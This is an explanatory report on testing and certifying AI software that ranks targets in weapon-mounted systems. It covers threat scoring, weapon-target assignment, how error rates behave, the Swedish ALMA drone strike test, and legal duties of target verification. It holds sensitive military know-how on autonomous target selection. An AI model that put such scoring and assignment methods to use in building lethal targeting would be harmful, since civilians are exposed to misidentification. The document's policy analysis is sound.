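# Certifying AI that prioritises targets in weapon-mounted systems: testing, error rates, deception and human oversight

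## What the software does and what a certificate would say

Some weapons carry software that finds possible targets using a camera, thermal imager or radar on the weapon or its launcher. The software estimates what each object is and ranks the objects by how important or urgent it is to engage them, which is called target prioritisation. The sensors and software together make up a weapon-mounted system. The ranked list may go to a gunner, who decides whether to fire, or directly to the weapon.

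Weapons that select their own targets predate the current wave of artificial intelligence. In the early 1990s, Israel's Harpy drone could find and destroy enemy radar emitters on its own. Such weapons work from a target profile, a stored set of sensor characteristics that the software treats as marking a target. A profile can be as crude as a radar frequency. Blanchard and Bruun (2025), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting*, point out that a weapon can select a target by itself without AI, and that some people count landmines as such weapons. With machine learning, developers train the software on thousands of examples instead of writing the rules by hand. The trained software can pick out a vehicle in a cluttered street, which a radar-frequency match cannot, but it is much harder to test.

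Before a state fields such a weapon, someone in authority must formally decide that it is good enough for a particular use. This decision is called certification. Its value depends on exactly what the authority has certified, which depends on where the software sits in the weapon.

### From sensor to shot

There are eight steps from the first sensor signal to the end of an engagement, though real systems merge or repeat some of them.

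1. **Detect.** The software finds something that stands out from the background, such as a patch of warm pixels or a radar return.
2. **Track.** It links detections over time into one moving object and estimates position and speed.
3. **Classify.** It assigns the object to a type (person, lorry, tank, quadcopter), usually with a score for how confident the model is.
4. **Identify.** It settles whose object this is, and whether it is one that the force means to attack. An army lorry and an aid agency's lorry can be the same model, so a correct classification may leave this step wide open.
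5. **Rank.** It scores the remaining candidates and orders them.
6. **Assign a weapon.** It matches each target to a gun, missile or drone that can reach it.
7. **Engage.** The weapon aims, fires at the chosen moment and, if it is a guided munition, homes in.
8. **Assess.** Someone or something checks the effect, and the result changes the list.

The US Department of Defense approves such weapons under *DoD Directive 3000.09, "Autonomy in Weapon Systems"* (2023). The directive's glossary lists much the same functions: acquiring, tracking and identifying potential targets, cueing them to operators, prioritising them, timing the shot and guiding the munition.

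Ranking comes fifth, so errors in the first four steps affect it. An object that the detector missed never reaches the list, and if the classifier mistook a tractor for an armoured vehicle, a ranking rule that works exactly as designed may put the tractor at the top. Losses also compound. If detection, classification and identification each succeed 95 per cent of the time, and their failures are independent, about 86 per cent of real targets reach the ranking step correctly labelled (0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95).

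In a gun turret on an armoured vehicle, the gunner sits inside at a screen. The software draws boxes around objects in the camera picture, ranks them and may swing the gun towards the highest-ranked one. The gunner looks and decides, and the software then helps to hold the aim. An air-defence battery may face many objects at once, with only seconds to deal with each, so the software runs nearly the whole chain. It estimates which incoming object will arrive first and what it threatens, pairs objects with interceptors, and checks afterwards whether anything got through. A loitering munition is an armed drone that circles over an area until it finds a target and then strikes it. Assigning a weapon is trivial because the munition is the weapon, but assessing the strike from on board is almost impossible because the strike destroys the camera.

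How hard the software is to test depends on which steps are machine-learned. The US Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025), written for government test teams, treats software built from human-written rules as ordinary software that can be tested with ordinary methods. Learned models pose a new problem because their outputs can change sharply after a tiny change in the input. A weapon might well combine a learned classifier with a hand-written ranking rule, and a tester would then need quite different evidence for each.

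All eight steps belong to what military planners call mission execution. Blanchard and Bruun describe this as one phase of a longer cycle. Commanders first set their objectives, then develop target lists and choose means of attack, and after the mission they assess the result. Decision-support systems, which recommend targets to the people who make the decision to attack, can be used in every phase. A wrong identification by one of these systems causes harm only if a person acts on it, whereas an autonomous weapon can act on its own error directly. The turret in the example above does not fit neatly into either category, because its software is part of a weapon but only advises the operator. Blanchard and Bruun acknowledge that the distinction can blur depending on how a force uses the system.

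### Who makes the choice

There are three usual arrangements between operator and machine.

In the most restrictive arrangement, the operator approves each target. The Pentagon calls this a semi-autonomous weapon system, and many academics call it "human in the loop". In the next, the weapon can select and engage targets without approval, while an operator watches and can stop it (operator-supervised, or "human on the loop"). In the last, the weapon selects and engages targets after activation, and nobody has to watch. US policy treats the last two as autonomous weapon systems because both can select and engage targets without further operator input.

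The ranking software may be identical in all three. Under the Department of Defense directive, a weapon may prioritise targets and remain semi-autonomous if the operator keeps control over which individual targets or "specific target groups" it engages. If the weapon is instead allowed to fire at whichever target ranks highest, it becomes autonomous, even though the ranking code has not changed.

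Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (2026) reports that Altius drones, made by the American company Anduril, can carry out the whole mission cycle by themselves. Anduril has marketed the Altius as having an operator on the loop, but its chief executive said in a 2023 interview that the operator makes the final call once the drone has found a potential target. The same drone therefore fits at least two of the three arrangements, depending on its settings and orders. The manufacturer of the Turkish Kargu-2 drone says that a human operator fully performs its precision strikes. After a United Nations report on the drone's possible use in Libya without a data link, however, some analysts concluded that it had operated autonomously, which the company disputes.

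Even when an operator approves a "specific target group", it can be unclear which objects the approval covers. The group may be a particular formation of enemy tanks. A Just Security article argues that the Pentagon has not made clear how tightly bound such a group must be, and suggests that "any armored vehicle" would probably be too broad. The directive is clearer on this than the article implies, because its glossary expressly rules out a general class of targets or a particular model of tank. But the article also gives a harder case. A brigade sends a swarm of drones against a tank formation that reconnaissance saw 20 minutes earlier, and by the time the swarm arrives the tanks have scattered to find cover. If the drones now search the area for single tanks, their software is deciding which objects still belong to the group that the commander approved. The directive's definition does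 not settle whether that still counts as the operator's selection.

These labels are US policy and academic shorthand, and states have not agreed on them as legal categories. In September 2026, a group of governmental experts meeting under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons did reach consensus on a characterisation of lethal autonomous weapon systems. It covers weapons and technological components that operate together and are capable of identifying, selecting and engaging a target, with loss of life, "without intervention by a human being operating the system". Aurel Sari's *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL:Talk!, 2026) argues that the word "capable" widens the scope considerably. The US definition of a semi-autonomous weapon depends instead on what the weapon is *intended* to do. Read literally, the UN wording could cover a drone that can attack alone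 but is set to require human approval first. The two texts are closer on target classes. According to a United Nations transcript, the chair explained at the group's final session that a weapon which receives only a category of targets and chooses objects within it still falls inside the characterisation.

None of this is binding yet. *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026) reports that a conference in Geneva in November gave the experts two years to develop an instrument and left open whether it would be a binding protocol. American terminology is changing too. In mid-2026 a White House memorandum gave the Pentagon 90 days to review and update its directive. The Pentagon's revised targeting doctrine, which NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets* describes from a Bloomberg report, defines "human in the loop" by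 who initiates an action, not by who selects the target. A certificate should therefore describe in plain words what the operator does, without using the label "human in the loop".

### Six words that people confuse

In a **test**, testers put real or simulated objects in front of the system and record what happens. The resulting measurements do not amount to approval of the system.

**Engineering verification** checks whether the system meets its specification, and **validation** checks whether it serves its intended use. If the specification demands that a classifier find 95 per cent of tanks in a set of summer photographs, and it does, the classifier has been verified but not yet validated for a unit that will fight in snow. The Department of Defense guidebook describes a hypothetical detector for chemical attacks. If the contractor's performance targets reward only a high probability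 of detection, training will penalise missed attacks heavily and increase false alarms, possibly until soldiers cannot use the device even though it meets its specification. The same could happen to a turret if its developers' bonus depended on how many targets it found.

In US practice, **accreditation** means that a designated authority officially decides to accept a model, simulation or dataset for a specific purpose, based on the verification and validation evidence. The testers may or may not be the people who make that decision.

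**Legal review** is a job for lawyers. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty on the protection of war victims, requires the treaty's parties to examine whether a new weapon could be used lawfully. A weapon's reliability alone does not determine whether it passes that review.

**Certification** is a formal decision by an authority that a stated configuration meets stated requirements for a stated use. A system usually needs several. The guidebook's list for American programmes includes safety, cybersecurity, interoperability between the services, airworthiness for anything that flies, and approval under Directive 3000.09. Each has its own authority and covers different concerns, so a manufacturer who calls a product "certified" may mean only that it has met one set of requirements, such as not interfering with another service's radios.

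Lawyers and engineers use "verification" to mean different things. In the law of armed conflict, it is the duty of those who plan or decide on an attack to do everything feasible to confirm that the target is lawful. Verifying a classifier in a laboratory does not show that anyone verified a lorry it later picked out. This report always calls the legal duty "target verification".

### What the certificate has to name

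Here is what a useful certificate might look like for the gun turret. Every detail is invented.

> Software build 7.3, on turret model A with thermal camera B, may propose tanks and tracked infantry carriers of the listed types as targets. It may do so only at 300 to 2,000 metres, in open country, by day or night, without heavy rain or smoke, and where any decoys are of the listed types. A trained gunner must approve each engagement. The software labels fewer than 1 in 1,000 of the civilian vehicles in view as targets, at 95 per cent confidence.

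The certificate lists the software version, the weapon and sensor, the target types, the operator's role, and the operating envelope, meaning the conditions and enemy measures for which testers have demonstrated the performance. Its last sentence gives an error rate and a statistical confidence level. Having 95% confidence that the error rate is below 1 in 1,000 means that, if the true rate were 1 in 1,000 or worse, testing would produce a result at least as good as the one obtained no more than 5 times in 100. This is separate from the confidence score that the classifier assigns to each object on the screen.

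The statement loses most of its meaning if any of these items is removed. Replacing camera B with a sharper one changes every image that reaches the classifier, perhaps for the better, but nobody has measured the effect. If the turret can fire without the gunner's approval, the same 1 in 1,000 becomes a rate of attacks on civilian vehicles instead of a rate of bad suggestions.

Certifying "the algorithm" is a problem because a trained model's error rate depends on the inputs it receives. The guidebook also distinguishes the robustness of a model from that of the system around it, and warns that components and people can interact in unintended ways. A monitor may catch a poor model's worst outputs, and an interface may lead a tired gunner to agree with everything a good model suggests. *Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) argues more broadly that debates about military AI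 should name particular systems and their uses, because a criticism of one often does not apply to another. It adds that a system by itself rarely shows whether its use is permissible, and that context and limits on use usually matter more. Approval of one system, including official certification, likewise often does not carry over to another.

Under the American directive, a senior approval already stops covering an autonomous weapon if its algorithms, missions, operating environments, target sets or expected enemy countermeasures differ substantially from those the reviewers approved. The list does not name sensors, which is odd because these weapons depend so heavily on them, but a new camera would presumably count if it required a change in the algorithms.

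Even a certificate that specifies precise operating conditions can miss failures within them. For an aircraft, an envelope of speeds and altitudes is a useful guide to performance because behaviour inside it changes smoothly and physics predicts where the exceptions lie, such as near the speed of sound. For many learned models, according to the Department of Defense guidebook, unacceptable performance can occur intermittently anywhere in the space of conditions, not just at the edges, and no theory predicts where. A turret that does well at 500 metres and at 700 may do badly at 600 in a certain light, for no apparent reason. Average performance inside the envelope is therefore not enough evidence, and the guidebook recommends characterising the worst case separately, with tests that search for failures between the planned test points.

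Narrow certificates also go out of date quickly, because developers retrain models often, and every authority will be under pressure to apply an old approval to a changed model. The St. Kitts Nevis Observer's *Department of War Accelerates Counter-UAS Employment to Defend American Airspace Sovereignty* reproduces a US memorandum on counter-drone weapons, under which one safety review is enough for a given weapon in a given configuration and use, until a material change brings a new risk. The rule is sensible and applies to the right unit, but someone must still judge whether a retrained classifier is the same configuration. That is hard to judge for a learned model, because the size of a code change is a poor guide to how much the model's behaviour has changed.

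## How a list of possible targets is scored and ranked

The invented certificate for the gun turret limits how often the software labels a civilian vehicle as a target, but not how high a mislabelled vehicle may appear in the ranked list, and the gunner will probably look at the top of the list first. Much of the public literature on building these lists comes from air defence, where engineers divide the work into threat evaluation and weapon assignment. Threat evaluation scores each detected object by the danger it poses to whatever the battery is protecting. Weapon assignment then determines which guns or missiles, if any, to use against which objects. Many such systems are in service, but armed forces rarely publish how theirs work, so the open literature is mostly generic models.

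### What goes into a score

A threat score depends on an object's capability to damage the defended assets and its intent to do so (Johansson and Falkman, 2008, *A survivability-based testbed for comparing threat evaluation algorithms*). No sensor measures either directly, so software infers capability mainly from the object's type, since a ground-attack aircraft carries bombs and a trainer usually does not, and intent from distance, speed and heading. One common measure is the closest point of approach, which is how near the object would pass to the defended site if it kept flying straight.

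Suppose an aircraft is 10 km east and 2 km north of an air base, flying due west at 250 metres per second. It will pass 2 km from the base in 40 seconds. If the radar's estimate of its heading is off by five degrees, the software will calculate a closest approach of about 1.1 km or 2.9 km, depending on the direction of the error. Even a perfect measurement would not reveal the pilot's intent, because an airliner approaching a nearby runway may fly the same line. *Evaluating the Performance of TEWA Systems*, a thesis on software for threat evaluation and weapon allocation, calls inferring hostility "far from a trivial task".

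*From Detection to Autonomous Action* (2026), by the Swedish AI company Scaleout, describes a drone built with the company's software that looks for ground vehicles. The drone ranks the vehicles with a weighted scoring formula whose criteria can change from mission to mission. Scaleout does not publish the formula, but mentions that detections differ in their class, their confidence and how many times the drone has seen the object.

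An error in one of these inputs can cause an error in another. The Scaleout drone has no range sensor, so it estimates distance by comparing an object's apparent size with the expected size for that type of object. If the software mistakes a van 2 metres tall for a missile launcher 4 metres tall, it will estimate that the van is twice as far away as it is. The drone averages its position estimates over many frames, which reduces random jitter, but averaging would not remove an error that the same wrong label produces in every frame. A tester who introduces class and distance errors separately would miss this link between them.

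### Rules, probabilities and learned scores

The simplest way to combine the inputs is a set of written rules. An object might get five points for being a ground-attack aircraft, three for a path that passes within 2 km and two for arriving within a minute. Anyone can trace where a score came from. The drawback is that a tiny difference in an input can change the score sharply. An aircraft due to pass at 1.99 km gets three points that one due to pass at 2.01 km does not, although the difference is almost too small for the radar to measure.

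A Bayesian method updates probabilities as evidence arrives. Suppose that 10 per cent of the aircraft approaching a base are hostile, and that 60 per cent of hostile aircraft and 10 per cent of the others descend towards it. When the software observes a descent, it raises the probability that the aircraft is hostile from 10 to 40 per cent. If 90 per cent of hostile aircraft and 20 per cent of the others fail to answer an identification signal, a failure to answer raises it further, to 75 per cent.

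The second update assumes that descent and silence are independent for aircraft on the same side, but they may not be. A single hit could disable a friendly aircraft's radio and force it to descend towards the base, and the calculation would treat these two effects as independent evidence. The result looks more exact than a points system, but it depends on conditional probabilities that somebody had to estimate, often with little data about real attacks.

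Evidential networks are a related method that can leave some weight on "unknown" instead of dividing it all between hostile and friendly. *An Evidential Network Approach Applied to Threat Evaluation in Above Water Warfare*, an Australian defence report, reviewed one for use at sea, using an algorithm previously applied only to air threats. The aim was a decision aid whose ranking operators would consider alongside their own. The software needed more development, including a graphical interface.

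A learned scorer replaces the formula with a model trained on example scenes. Experts or an older formula usually supply the scores for these scenes. If a neural network reproduces the scores almost perfectly on new scenes, its developers have shown only that it imitates the source well. It will also copy any mistakes in the source, and nobody can find them by reading its rules, as they could with a formula.

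### Matching weapons to targets

The ranked list does not by itself determine where to shoot. The standard mathematical version of that question is the weapon-target assignment problem, which for a defender means minimising the expected value of the threats that survive:

$$\min \sum_j V_j \prod_i (1-p_{ij})^{x_{ij}}$$

Here $V_j$ is the value placed on threat $j$, $p_{ij}$ is the probability that one shot from weapon type $i$ destroys it, and $x_{ij}$ is the number of shots weapon type $i$ fires at it. No weapon type can fire more shots than it has. The product is the chance that threat $j$ survives every shot fired at it, assuming each shot succeeds or fails independently.

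If two threats are valued at 10 and 4, and two interceptors each have a 70 per cent chance of destroying either one, firing both at the more valuable threat leaves an expected surviving threat value of 0.9 + 4 = 4.9. Firing one at each leaves 3 + 1.2 = 4.2, which is better. If the lesser threat were worth only 2, firing both at the more valuable one would leave 2.9, against 3.6 for splitting them. The best plan changes when the lesser threat's value crosses 3, even if the threats' flight and the interceptors stay the same.

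Going down the list and giving each threat the best available weapon can also waste shots. Suppose gun 1 can hit threat A with probability 0.8 or threat B with probability 0.7, while gun 2 can hit only A, with probability 0.7. Each threat is worth 10. If gun 1 fires at A, its best shot, gun 2 can only fire at A as well, and the expected value destroyed is 9.4. Assigning gun 1 to B and gun 2 to A raises it to 14.

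Finding the best plan gets much harder as the number of interceptors and threats grows. Twenty different interceptors, each aimed at one of 20 threats, allow about 10^26 plans. The general problem is NP-hard, which means that the running time of every known method that always finds the best plan grows explosively in the worst cases. Exact methods can still solve many moderate cases, but a battery with only seconds to decide may use a shortcut that finds a good plan fast. Testers can run a shortcut on problems small enough to solve exactly and measure how far its plans fall short of the best ones.

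The choice of method also affects which plan counts as best. *A Novel Two-Stage Dynamic Decision Support based Optimal Threat Evaluation* (2009) uses a variant of the stable marriage algorithm, which pairs weapons with threats so that no weapon and threat could be matched to each other instead and both get a higher-ranked match. Such a stable set of pairs may not have the lowest expected loss. *A tri-objective, dynamic weapon assignment model for surface-based air defence* (Lötter and van Vuuren, 2016) uses three objectives at once. A plan that does better on one objective often does worse on another, so somebody has to choose between plans.

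### How a classification error changes the order

The 2009 model takes its kill probabilities and a lethality index from stored libraries of weapons and threats. Its threat library covers transport and trainer aircraft as well as fighters. If a transport were mislabelled as a ground-attack aircraft, the model would use the wrong entry.

A simpler score shows how much this can matter. The score is the probability that an object is of a certain type multiplied by the value assigned to that type. Object A has a 0.7 probability of being a type valued at 10, and object B has a 0.95 probability of being a type valued at 4. The table changes one assumption at a time.

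| Assumption | Score of A | Score of B | Ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|
| As stated | 7.0 | 3.8 | A |
| A's true probability is 0.3 | 3.0 | 3.8 | B |
| Hitting a non-target costs 20 | 1.0 | 2.8 | B |
| B's type is worth 9 | 7.0 | 8.55 | B |

A stays ahead unless its probability falls below 0.38. The error in the second row would therefore have to be large to change the ranking, but a model could plausibly be that overconfident about objects unlike those it was trained on.

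The first row is troubling even if every number in it is right. A has a 30 per cent chance of being something else, compared with 5 per cent for B, but the formula still ranks A first because its supposed type has a value of 10. In the third row, the score subtracts 20 for each expected strike on a non-target, which reverses the order. Many people would object to scoring a civilian's death on the same scale as a tank. A designer can avoid that by setting a minimum probability that an object must reach before the software ranks it. With a minimum of 0.9, A would never enter the list, however valuable its supposed type. The minimum does not correct for a badly calibrated classifier, because it relies on the classifier's probabilities.

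### Why mistakes collect at the top

If a scene contains 100 harmless objects, such as cars, sheds and tractors, and there is an independent 1 per cent chance that the classifier will strongly match each one to a target, the chance of at least one strong false match is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63 per cent. If such a match scores higher than the real targets, a harmless object will head the list in nearly two scenes out of three, even though the classifier is right about 99 per cent of these objects.

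The same thing happens when the scores are merely noisy. Suppose that 100 objects all deserve the same score, and that the software's estimates scatter around it in a bell curve. The highest estimate will on average be about 2.5 standard deviations too high, compared with about 1.5 if there were only ten objects. Economists call this the winner's curse, after auctions in which the winning bidder tends to be whoever overestimated the item's value most.

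In principle, good calibration prevents this. If 90 per cent of the objects given a probability of 0.9 are targets, selecting the objects with high scores causes no problem. But a calibration figure for a whole test set comes mostly from the many objects with low scores, so it can look excellent even when the few highest scores are badly wrong. Calibration also depends on how common real targets are (the base rate).

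The figure of 63 per cent depends on the errors being independent. If the harmless objects were 100 identical vans in the same light, the classifier might get all of them right in 99 scenes and all of them wrong in the hundredth. The average error rate would be the same, but errors would affect far fewer scenes, with many more in each. The length of the search also matters, because Scaleout's drone processes 30 frames a second and updates its ranking as detections arrive. A 200-second search would give it 6,000 frames in which a false match could briefly take first place. Neighbouring frames are nearly identical, so the number of independent chances is much smaller, though certainly more than one. Requiring several sightings before an object can lead the list would help with brief false matches, but not with a shed that looks like a launcher from every angle.

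Unless the software can return an empty list, it will rank something first even when the scene contains no target.

Testers therefore need to measure results per scene as well as per object. They should record how often the first entry is a non-target, how often any protected object appears among the first three, and what happens in scenes with nothing to find. *Certifiable Artificial Intelligence Through Data Fusion* (Blasch, Bin and Liu, 2021) makes a similar distinction between measures of performance, such as accuracy, and measures of effectiveness, such as how useful an output is for a decision. It treats the ROC curve, a common summary of classifiers, as a measure of performance. The curve plots the detection rate against the false-alarm rate as the threshold changes, and its output still has to go to a later step that makes the decision. If a weapon attacks whatever ranks highest,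 the ranking itself determines what is attacked.

### Values that people assign

People decide how much each type of target is worth, perhaps 10 for one vehicle and 4 for another. These weights are judgments about military value that the classifier cannot make. If they are wrong or out of date, the weapon can go after the wrong target even when the classifier labels every object correctly. An armoured bridge-laying vehicle, for example, may be the most important target on the battlefield the night before a river crossing and hardly matter two days later. Similarly, the classifier still labels a burnt-out tank as a tank, although the wreck has almost no military value.

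The weights also set trade-offs between target types, which the people who write them may not realise. Because the software multiplies each weight by the probability of a hit, weights of 10 and 4 make a 40 per cent chance of hitting the first type worth as much as a certain hit on the second. An officer who only meant "this type before that one" could just as well have written 10 and 9, which would put B on top, as the last row of the table shows. Whoever sets the weights should therefore answer questions about trade-offs ("would you give up a sure hit on this for an even chance at that?") instead of filling in a column of numbers.

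The scoring needs to be validated separately from the classifier. Testers can feed the ranking software perfect labels, so that any bad choice must come from the scoring. They can also vary the weights across the range that experienced officers consider reasonable, and count how often the top-ranked target changes. If it rarely changes, the exact weights matter little, but if it changes in a third of scenes, the choice of target depends heavily on whose weights the software uses. If users can adjust the weights for each mission, a unit could change the weapon's behaviour after certification without touching the code, so the certificate would have to state which settings it covers.

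### When experts disagree about the order

Testing a ranking requires something to compare it with, and experts may not agree. Suppose three officers rank objects A, B and C. The first ranks them A, B, C, the second B, C, A, and the third C, A, B. Two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A, so there is no majority order to compare the software's ranking with.

Several standard statistics measure how closely rankings agree. Kendall's tau is the share of pairs of objects that two rankings put in the same order, minus the share they put in opposite orders. It runs from −1 for reversed rankings to 1 for identical ones. Spearman's rho is based on how far each object's position differs between the two rankings. Kendall's W measures agreement across a whole panel of experts. If the officers' rankings agree with each other at a tau of only 0.6, requiring the software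 to reach 0.9 against one officer's ranking mostly tests whether it has copied that officer.

Rank correlation measures such as Kendall's tau treat every position alike, which makes them a poor fit for weapons. If an expert ranks five objects A, B, C, D, E, a program that swaps A and B gets a tau of 0.8, and so does one that swaps D and E. The first swap sends the munition to a different object, while the second may have no consequence. Measures used for search engines suit this purpose better because they give more weight to the first few results. It may be more useful still to ask each expert which objects would be acceptable or unacceptable as a first choice, then count how often the software picks one that any expert ruled out. Experts who disagree about the exact order may still agree on which first choices are unacceptable.

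In air defence, testers can evaluate a ranking without relying on expert opinion by simulating the attack and seeing what survives. Johansson and Falkman's testbed compares threat evaluation algorithms on survivability. The result also depends on the weapon assignment that follows and on how realistic the simulated attackers are, but it does measure something the defenders care about. There is no equally direct measure for a loitering munition choosing between a radar vehicle and a command vehicle, because the benefit of destroying either depends on the rest of the battle.

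### The ALMA flight in Sweden

In January 2026 a small drone flew over a Swedish test range, found several objects and ranked an armoured engineering vehicle as the most valuable. It then flew to the vehicle and dropped an explosive. TechRadar's *This NATO-backed drone AI picked its own target and struck it* reports that the flight was part of ALMA (Affordable Loitering Modular Ammunition), a programme run by the arms manufacturer BAE Systems Bofors, and that Scaleout supplied the AI. BAE's release about the event does not mention the strike.

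People set the parameters of the mission and pressed the button that started it. A pilot stayed connected to the drone throughout and could have taken over, but did not intervene. According to Tom's Hardware's *Autonomous NATO strike drone uses Nvidia Jetson Orin Nano*, the parameters were to engage an armoured engineering vehicle. If so, people had largely decided before take-off which type of target would come first. After about 200 seconds of searching, the software recognised a vehicle of that type, estimated its location and steered the drone there. The whole mission took less than 320 seconds. Under the UN characterisation, the software's role still counts as selecting a target.

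It is unclear how targets were ranked on this flight. Scaleout's *Sovereign Edge AI Infrastructure* states only that the ALMA logic selects targets according to mission requirements and real-time data about the environment. The weighted formula comes from Scaleout's February article about a demonstration at Karlskoga, where the target types were launcher, command and radar vehicles. Tom's Hardware treats that demonstration as a separate event.

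The flight shows that detection, ranking and attack can run on a small drone without outside computing, but it is very weak evidence of how often the ranking is right. If there were four objects on the range, a drone choosing at random would have had a one-in-four chance of striking the right one. Neither news account gives the number of attempts or describes the objects the drone rejected. Those objects affect how hard the test was, since a snowbank is much easier to reject than a civilian lorry.

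A few more flights on the same range could have tested the ranking itself. Testers could have kept the same vehicles and changed the weights, which should have sent the drone to a different vehicle. They could also have removed the engineering vehicle, in which case the drone should have come back without attacking anything, unless its orders allowed a second choice.

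## What the law of armed conflict requires to be verified

In a war, whoever launched the Swedish drone would have had to check, as far as possible, whether the vehicle was a lawful target, a step that isn't needed on a test range.

Three sets of rules are relevant to that check. The rule of distinction allows attackers to aim only at military objectives, which include enemy fighters and objects that contribute effectively to the enemy's military action. They may not aim at civilians, except those taking a direct part in the fighting. The rule of proportionality forbids an attack on a lawful target if the attacker can expect civilian harm that is excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage. Article 57 of Additional Protocol I sets out the precautions attackers must take before and during an attack to spare civilians.

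One of these precautions is target verification. Attackers must check, as far as feasible, that the target is a military objective and that no other rule in the Protocol protects it. Sari (2026), in *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems*, notes that this duty is also a rule of customary law, which binds states that never joined the Protocol.

### The four parts of target verification

Sari divides target verification into four parts, although the article reads as if it were a single act. Suppose a patrol reports a rocket launcher in an orchard. The attacker first has to gather information, such as drone pictures and intercepted radio messages. The attacker then has to assess how reliable that information is, because the pictures may be a day old or the launcher may be a dummy. Next, the attacker has to characterise the object in law, which is easy for a rocket launcher and harder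 for a school that soldiers may be sleeping in. The last part, which Sari calls individuation, is to confirm that the object about to be hit is that launcher and not the farm lorry parked two rows away.

Sari argues that an attacker must verify the particular object, and that deciding that rocket launchers in general are lawful targets does not meet this duty, because an attacker can get everything else right and still hit a farm lorry. International judges have reasoned similarly. When a UN tribunal tried a Yugoslav general over the shelling of Dubrovnik's Old Town, it did not accept a bare assertion that enemy forces might have been inside the walls. It looked for credible intelligence about the specific target and found none. In a case about attacks on Sarajevo, the appeal judges refused to treat attacks as lawful merely because of the kind of zone they fell in.

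Under the UK's military manual, the duty falls on anyone who has any discretion over how to carry out the attack, from a commander-in-chief to a single soldier who opens fire on his own initiative. By that standard, the gunner in the turret has the duty too, because the gunner can refuse a target that the software proposes.

The duty to verify also lasts until the attack. A headquarters stops being a military objective once the unit moves out, so the UK manual requires commanders to keep reviewing their target lists. Under the Danish and Norwegian manuals, putting a target on an approved list is not enough to meet this duty. A target profile stored in a munition is a kind of approved list, and nobody can review it in flight unless the munition has a data link.

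### How sure the attacker has to be

The treaty sets no maximum error rate. Early drafts by the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) would have required attackers to *ensure* that their targets were military. The negotiating states rejected this as unrealistic and settled on "everything feasible", which means whatever is practically possible in the circumstances, including military ones. An honest mistake after a proper check is therefore not in itself a violation, but a low average error rate does not excuse an attacker who skips a feasible check.

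States also disagree about how much certainty an attack requires. According to Sari, the UK gives the benefit of the doubt only when the doubt is substantial, while Norway requires that the target is more likely than not to be lawful. France and Spain require reasonable certainty. The United States requires an honest belief held in good faith, which rules out "mere speculation". The ICRC's commentary sets the strictest standard, under which an attacker with even slight doubt must seek more information.

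A classifier's accuracy does not show whether it meets any of these standards. Suppose a munition recognises 90 per cent of rocket launchers and mistakes 1 per cent of lorries for launchers. In an area with 10 launchers and 10 lorries, it will on average match 9 launchers and 0.1 lorries, so about 99 per cent of its matches are right. If the area has 1,000 lorries instead, it will on average match 9 launchers and 10 lorries. Fewer than half of its matches are then right, which fails the Norwegian standard, although its software and error rates are the same.

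Sari thinks the search for a fixed threshold is misguided, because the certainty required depends on the military advantage and on the harm a misidentification would cause. This is probably right for human attackers, but it is hard to apply to a weapon whose operator sets one confidence level before launch. A level that is reasonable for attacking a launcher about to fire on a town may be too low for attacking an empty one parked beside a hospital.

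### What Harpy and SPICE-250 do for themselves

*Target Selection by Machines* (Lieber Institute, 2026), Sari's summary of the longer paper, uses two Israeli weapons to show how people and machines divide the four parts between them.

An operator can launch the Harpy drone into an area without knowing where any target is. The drone circles, searches for radar signals, compares them with a library of hostile air-defence signatures and dives on a match. If the radar stops transmitting, the drone abandons the attack. Before launch, people decide that active hostile radars are military objectives, compile the library and set how close a match must be. After launch, the drone assesses the match and selects the specific radar to hit.

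The SPICE-250 is a guided bomb made by Rafael with a camera-based seeker. In its automatic target recognition mode, it learns the characteristics of target types before the strike and compares them with the seeker's images. Users set its policy for secondary targets in advance. People still do the legal characterisation and the weapon does the rest, but Sari considers the weapon's share larger than Harpy's. The bomb relies on visible features as proxies for the legally relevant facts, and it must track the same object from detection to strike.

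Some features indicate a lawful target much more reliably than others. A radar transmitting an air-defence signal is doing what makes it a target, whereas a vehicle shaped like a tank may be a museum piece. But a radar signature reveals only the type of radar, not its owner, and both sides in a war may use the same type. Someone must therefore establish before launch that no friendly or neutral radar of that type is in the area. Harpy breaks off its attack if the radar stops transmitting, but this does not replace that check, because a friendly radar may keep transmitting and an enemy radar is still a lawful target when silent.

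### Whether people must finish before activation

The ICRC holds that people must determine whether an attack is lawful, and that they cannot delegate this to a machine. Since nobody intervenes after activation, people must be satisfied by that moment that every strike the weapon might make would be lawful, across the whole area and for the whole time it operates. The ICRC proposes strict limits on target types, duration, area and situations of use because nobody could realistically make this assessment without them.

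Sari's Lieber Institute article raises three objections to a strict ban on delegating legal determinations to machines. First, the ICRC allows machines to perform technical tasks, but a weapon that collects sensor data and matches it to a profile is already doing part of what Article 57 requires, so technical and legal work cannot be clearly separated. Second, there is no specific object to classify at activation, so nobody can complete the duty then. Third, the ICRC rejects classifying objects as military objectives in advance and wants attackers to keep gathering information during the attack where feasible. If the attack begins at activation, the machine has to gather that information. Sari concludes that such a ban would make every autonomous weapon unlawful. The ICRC would prohibit only unpredictable autonomous weapons and those that target people, and would restrict the rest.

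The best answer to Sari is that a commander can know something about every object in an area without having located any of them. If reliable intelligence shows that all the radars of a certain type along 20 km of coast belong to the enemy, and will for the next hour, then any of them that Harpy attacks in that hour is an enemy radar. The commander has made a judgment about a definite set of objects in a definite place, rather than about an abstract category. On this view, Harpy's matching is a technical step like the homing of a heat-seeking missile, and few people would say that the missile verifies its target. The lorry example also supports the ICRC, because whether a match is good evidence depends on how many lorries are around, which is information the commander may have and the munition lacks.

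But this answer works only while the commander's knowledge remains accurate, which requires that the area contains few objects the sensor could confuse with the target and that the situation changes little before the strike. In a town with 1,000 lorries, no commander could honestly vouch for every possible match, so the ICRC's approach would rule out the launch. On Sari's approach, the launch might be lawful if the weapon could tell launchers from lorries well enough by itself. The two sides disagree most about the weapons that better classifiers would make possible, and much less about using Harpy on an empty coast.

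An approving authority can start measuring the false-match rate before the legal disagreement between the ICRC and Sari is settled, because the rate matters on both views. On the ICRC's view, the commander needs it to judge whether every strike would be lawful. On Sari's view, it helps to show whether the weapon can do the part delegated to it. The two views would lead to different operating envelopes, and the ICRC's would usually be much narrower.

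### Return, delegate or disengage

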